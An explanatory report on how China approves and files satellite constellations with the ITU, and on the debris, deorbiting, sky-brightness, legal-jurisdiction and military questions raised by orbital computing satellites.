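A Chinese company needs approval from the national planning commission before it builds a satellite. The industry ministry handles the frequency filing and licenses the satellite's radios, and the agency that oversees the defense industry licenses the launch. The operator then has to steer the satellite clear of others and bring it down at the end of its life.

ADA Space received approval for 60 satellites in February 2025. The approval requires it to finish building all 60 within 30 months of starting, or by about the autumn of 2027. By October 2026 it had launched 20. The company has also acknowledged building five earlier satellites without approval. It reported this to the commission and received no significant penalty.

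### Filing for frequencies

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, keeps the international register of satellite frequencies and coordinates new networks with earlier ones under binding treaty rules, according to its background paper *共揽一片天* (2014). It does not assign places in low Earth orbit, although people often speak of "orbital slots". The rules cover only radio, so laser links need no filing, but a computing satellite still needs a radio so that its operators can reach it through clouds.

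Companies file through their governments. According to a 2019 Chinese government list of filing documents, a Chinese operator has to give the ministry the planned orbits, frequencies, antenna beams and ground stations, and the satellites' expected mass and lifetime. It also has to explain what the system is for and assess the risk of interference.

The government then sends the ITU a first notice, called advance publication information. Other countries use it to look for conflicts with their own satellites, according to SpaceNews' *Chinese firm files plans for 10000 satellite constellation*. A more detailed coordination request follows, and the governments and operators concerned negotiate over any interference. Finally, the government notifies the ITU of the frequencies to be entered in the register.

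Chinese networks also have to coordinate with one another. Under China's interim rules on domestic coordination, the operator of a lower-priority network must avoid harmful interference with higher-priority networks and cannot demand protection from them. Priority depends partly on when the ministry received the complete filing. If CASC filed for a new computing network now, it would probably have to give way to the Guowang and Qianfan internet satellites on any shared frequencies.

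An operator must launch 10% of a constellation within nine years of filing, half within twelve and all of it within fourteen, according to *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (Forrester, 2026). These deadlines include the seven years allowed for bringing the frequencies into use, a limit the ITU (2024) reminded governments of in a circular. Advanced Television's *China wants 200,000 satellites* (2026) counts the launch deadlines as two, five and seven years from the end of that period. An editorial reposted as China Daily's *China, with recent ITU filings for 200,000+ satellites, calls for greater transparency* (2026) also gives two, five and seven years, but does not start the count after that period.

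The table applies them to CTC-1 and CTC-2, the two constellations that make up most of the December filings.

| Requirement | Years after filing | For CTC-1 and CTC-2 together |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the frequencies into use | 7 | End of 2032 |
| 10% of the satellites | 9 | 19,343 by the end of 2034 |
| 50% | 12 | 96,714 by the end of 2037 |
| 100% | 14 | 193,428 by the end of 2039 |

An operator that misses the first deadline may keep up to ten times as many satellites in its filing as it has launched, so 500 satellites in orbit would preserve a claim to 5,000.

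### What the December filings show

*我国新增超20万颗卫星申请* (Cui, 2026) reports that China filed for 203,000 satellites in 14 constellations between 25 and 31 December 2025. Two of the constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, account for 95% of the satellites. The filer is a new body, the Institute of Radio Spectrum Utilization and Technological Innovation.

Forrester's larger figure of 244,000 probably combines the two CTC constellations with China's earlier plans for very large constellations, rather than referring to a further filing. China in Space's *Chinese Constellation Operators Submit Plans for Almost 200,000 New Satellites* counts 50,730 satellites in those earlier plans, and adding the two CTC constellations gives 244,158.

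The newsletter describes ten of the new constellations, including networks for telephone service, connected devices and radar images, but it describes none as a computing network. CASC filed for none of the ten. The purpose of the two CTC constellations is unclear. One of the new institute's partners, a university in Nanjing, mentions monitoring and securing the radio spectrum at low altitudes, which is hard to connect with an AI data center. The remaining four constellations have only about 4,200 satellites together. One could be a computing network of the size that Chinese companies have announced, but the four are too small to include many such networks.

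ADA Space has its own filing. China in Space reported that the ITU had approved 2,800 satellites, while the company gives the number as 3,156. "Approved" overstates the filing's status, because the ITU checks whether a network follows the radio rules, not whether the operator can afford to build it.

Filing for far more satellites than anyone intends to launch has a precedent. E-Space filed for more than 300,000 through Rwanda in 2021, and statements by its founder and others indicate that it doesn't intend to build them all, according to Jonathan's Space Pages' *Enormous (`Mega') Satellite Constellations*. Launching both CTC constellations between 2027 and the end of 2039 would take about 41 satellites a day, more than 30 times China's rate in the first half of 2026. China in Space's *Chinese News Outlets Say Giant Constellation Filing Is Lawful* estimates that building the satellites with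 China's current and near-term factories would take at least a century.

China Daily's editorial called the filings "commitment rather than speculation", but the newspaper's own reporters, Cheng and Ma (2026), noted in *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion* that the networks still had to pass technical review and meet the deployment deadlines. Grey (2026), in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, concluded from the numbers alone that this was not a near-term deployment plan. The cautious reading is better, because the filings show that Chinese state bodies want priority over later applicants but very little about what China will launch.

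Filings could still give an early sign of CASC's intentions. Operators generally start the filing process two to seven years before launch, according to Cui, so a network due to start launching in 2028 should already be in the ITU's database or appear there soon. But CASC could avoid a new filing by using frequencies that another Chinese network has already secured.

### Debris that stays up

At about 400 km, the height of China's space station, thin air drags most debris down within a few years. Debris at 700 to 800 km, where the Beijing institute wants to build, can stay in orbit for decades or more than a century. Several of the worst debris events have happened in or near that band. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites at about 865 km in a 2007 missile test, and an American and a Russian satellite collided at about 790 km in 2009. In August 2024, the upper stage of a Chinese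 rocket broke into hundreds of pieces at around 800 km after delivering the first Qianfan satellites.

Even a very small piece of debris can disrupt a mission. In November 2025, the China Manned Space Agency postponed the return of the Shenzhou-20 crew because it suspected that debris had hit their spacecraft. Engineers found tiny cracks in a window of the return capsule, and the crew came home in Shenzhou-21 instead. China then launched an empty Shenzhou-22 to give the astronauts still on the station a way back. Data centers in orbit usually have no crew, so a similar strike would not endanger anyone on board, but nobody would be there to notice the damage.

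Marcy estimates that low orbit contains more than a million pieces of debris between 1 and 10 centimeters across. A one-kilogram piece hitting at 10 km per second would release as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. If a million pieces were spread evenly between 200 and 2,000 km, a 100-kilowatt satellite with nearly 700 square meters of panels and radiators would be hit about once every 12 years. A gigawatt fleet of 10,000 such satellites would be hit more than 800 times a year. Most hits would punch holes in thin panels and slightly reduce the satellite's power, but a hit on the computers or the fuel tank could destroy it.

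Satellites can avoid only the objects that somebody tracks, which are mostly larger than 10 centimeters. SpaceX's Starlink satellites make at least 144,400 avoidance maneuvers every six months, or about 30 a year each, according to China in Space. At that rate, 10,000 Chinese computing satellites would make more than 800 a day. Other operators would need to know about each maneuver, since it changes the satellite's path. Chinese officials have complained about this problem with Starlink, and China Daily says China's space station has had to move out of the satellites' way.

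Dawn-dusk orbits add another difficulty because satellites can travel around them in either direction, and those going opposite ways cross near the equator at a relative speed of almost 15 km per second. Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026), in *Rings in the Sky*, infer that Blue Origin would put its opposing rings of satellites at different heights so that they never meet. But no international body assigns these heights, so Chinese and American operators would have to agree on them.

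### Bringing large satellites down

A satellite at 750 km needs a velocity change of about 200 meters per second to drop low enough to burn up on its next pass through the atmosphere. One of Turyshev's 4.4-tonne computing satellites would need nearly 300 kilograms of chemical fuel to do this. Electric engines need much less fuel but take months, during which the satellite has to stay under control. ADA Space describes its satellites as sinking gradually and burning up completely. That is reasonable at 500 km, but near the 1,000 km upper limit of its planned network, a satellite relying on drag alone could take centuries to come down.

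Boley and colleagues put the failure rate of Starlink satellites in orbit at about 1%. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 would leave about 100 dead satellites in each five-year generation. Once they started to tumble, their large panels would meet more air resistance, so they would fall sooner than compact satellites of the same weight, but they would probably still stay in orbit for many years.

If each satellite lasted five years, about 2,000 would re-enter every year, or 24 tonnes of hardware a day. Parts that survive could hit people or aircraft unless the operator aims them at an empty stretch of ocean.

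A single gigawatt platform would be much harder to dispose of. By Turyshev's weight figures, it would be roughly 80 to 140 times as heavy as the International Space Station. Marcy also expects a structure kilometers across to have difficulty dodging debris. The Beijing institute's plan to dock modules together would make disposal easier, because the operator could detach an old module and bring it down separately if its engine still worked after years in orbit.

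### How bright a data center would look

In a March 2026 study, Marcy calculates how large a five-gigawatt data center built as a single structure would look from the ground. If its solar panels converted 25% of sunlight to electricity, they would need to cover about 15 square kilometers, a square nearly 4 km on each side. At an altitude of 550 km, the square would span 0.42 degrees, almost as wide as the full Moon.

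Marcy estimates the brightness by scaling up from a Starlink satellite with 105 square meters of panels. The data center's panels would have about 140,000 times that area and reflect proportionally more light. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a lower number is brighter and a difference of five is a factor of 100. The Starlink satellites have magnitudes of 6 to 7.5, which makes them barely visible at best. The data center would reach −5.5 to −7, brighter than Venus, which reaches about −4. By the same scaling, a one-gigawatt structure would be roughly as bright as Venus.

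The result is plausible as a rough warning, but the geometry is too simple. Panels that face the Sun in a dawn-dusk orbit look edge-on from directly below, and after dark an observer sees mostly their unlit backs. Marcy also writes in the abstract that the structure would block stars for minutes, but in the text that it would block them for seconds. At orbital speed, a 4 km structure would pass in front of a star in about half a second.

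*The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* (2026) finds that a 16-square-kilometer data center would reflect 730,000 times as much light as an older, smaller Starlink model. It also reports observations of the International Space Station and China's space station lit by the Moon, so a very large structure might be visible even in the Earth's shadow.

Thousands of separate satellites are a more likely design, and Boley and colleagues modeled several American proposals of that kind. They treated each satellite as a simple reflecting sphere with a cross-section of 800 square meters. They counted the satellites that would be brighter than magnitude 5 and well above the horizon on a winter evening at 30 degrees latitude, about that of Hangzhou and Chengdu. In the model, the count was about 6,000 for Blue Origin's network and about 1,500 for Cowboy Space's, which would have 20,000 satellites.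 An observer there can see about 470 stars that bright.

In a gigawatt fleet of 10,000 satellites, each nearly as large, about 750 to 1,200 would be visible if the counts scale with fleet size, or roughly two for every visible star. Coatings and careful pointing could make them much dimmer. The International Astronomical Union recommends keeping satellites below 600 km and fainter than about magnitude 7, but Boley and colleagues note that the operators of Guowang and Qianfan have not published any efforts to dim theirs.

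The damage to research depends on the telescope. Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026) simulated nearly a million satellites passing over the Rubin Observatory, a telescope in Chile that photographs wide areas of sky, in *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin*. In the simulation, satellites left streaks in about 20% of the telescope's exposures over a year and up to 80% on the worst nights. Each simulated satellite draws 400 kilowatts, more than three times as much as SpaceX's first design. CASC's 10,000 satellites would spoil far fewer exposures, but their streaks would add to those from other operators' satellites.

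Infrared telescopes get no relief when the satellites enter the Earth's shadow, because radiators glow in infrared light at any hour.

### Which country's law applies

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Computing on a satellite registered by China is therefore subject to Chinese law, whether a state company or a private one owns the satellite. Governments must also authorize and supervise what their companies do in space, and they are responsible to other countries for it.

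Other countries' laws still apply on the ground. If a French hospital sent patient records to an AI model on a Chinese satellite, European privacy law would cover the hospital and Chinese authorities could demand the data from the operator, wherever the satellite was at the time.

Liability depends on where the damage occurs. Under a 1972 convention, a launching state must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight even if nobody was careless. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed compensation and the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars. For a collision in orbit, the state claiming compensation has to prove fault, which is difficult if neither operator shares its tracking data.

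The public register has too little detail, and is updated too slowly, for anyone to track how much computing power a country has in orbit. A United Nations document of September 2025 lists 179 objects that China launched in 2023, but gives only their basic orbits and general functions. China submitted the list on 30 December 2024, nearly two years after the first of those launches.

### Military use and attack

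The techniques used to detect fires in satellite images can also detect warships. A ship travelling at 30 knots covers about 220 km in four hours, so a four-hour-old image leaves a large area to search. If the satellite reports the ship's position within five minutes, the ship will have moved less than 5 km. Armed forces therefore have a strong reason to want satellites to analyse images on board, which would take only a few kilowatts per satellite.

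There is no public evidence that the Three-Body or Star Compute satellites do such work. Yu Guobin, the official at China's defense-industry regulator who has promoted space computing, lists emergency response, marine observation, aviation, shipping and polar expeditions as uses, according to Xinhua, but this does not rule out military uses. If an army rented time on a commercial satellite, an enemy might treat the satellite as a military target, and its other customers could lose service.

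Jamming is the cheapest form of attack. A strong transmitter on the ground can drown out radio signals to or from a satellite. Laser links are much harder to jam because an attacker would have to shine light into a small telescope from almost exactly the right direction. Hackers can also attack the network's equipment on the ground. In February 2022, on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of ground modems that used a Viasat communications satellite. Computing satellites have to accept new software from the ground, which gives hackers another possible way in.

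Supporters of large constellations reply that a spread-out network is hard to disable, which is true for missile attacks. Destroying 100 of 10,000 equally powerful satellites would remove only 1% of the computing power, and the debris would also threaten the attacker's own satellites. The advantage disappears if the satellites share a weakness, such as a flaw in their software or dependence on a few ground stations. A nuclear explosion in orbit could also damage many satellites at once. Radiation from an American test in 1962 disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit.
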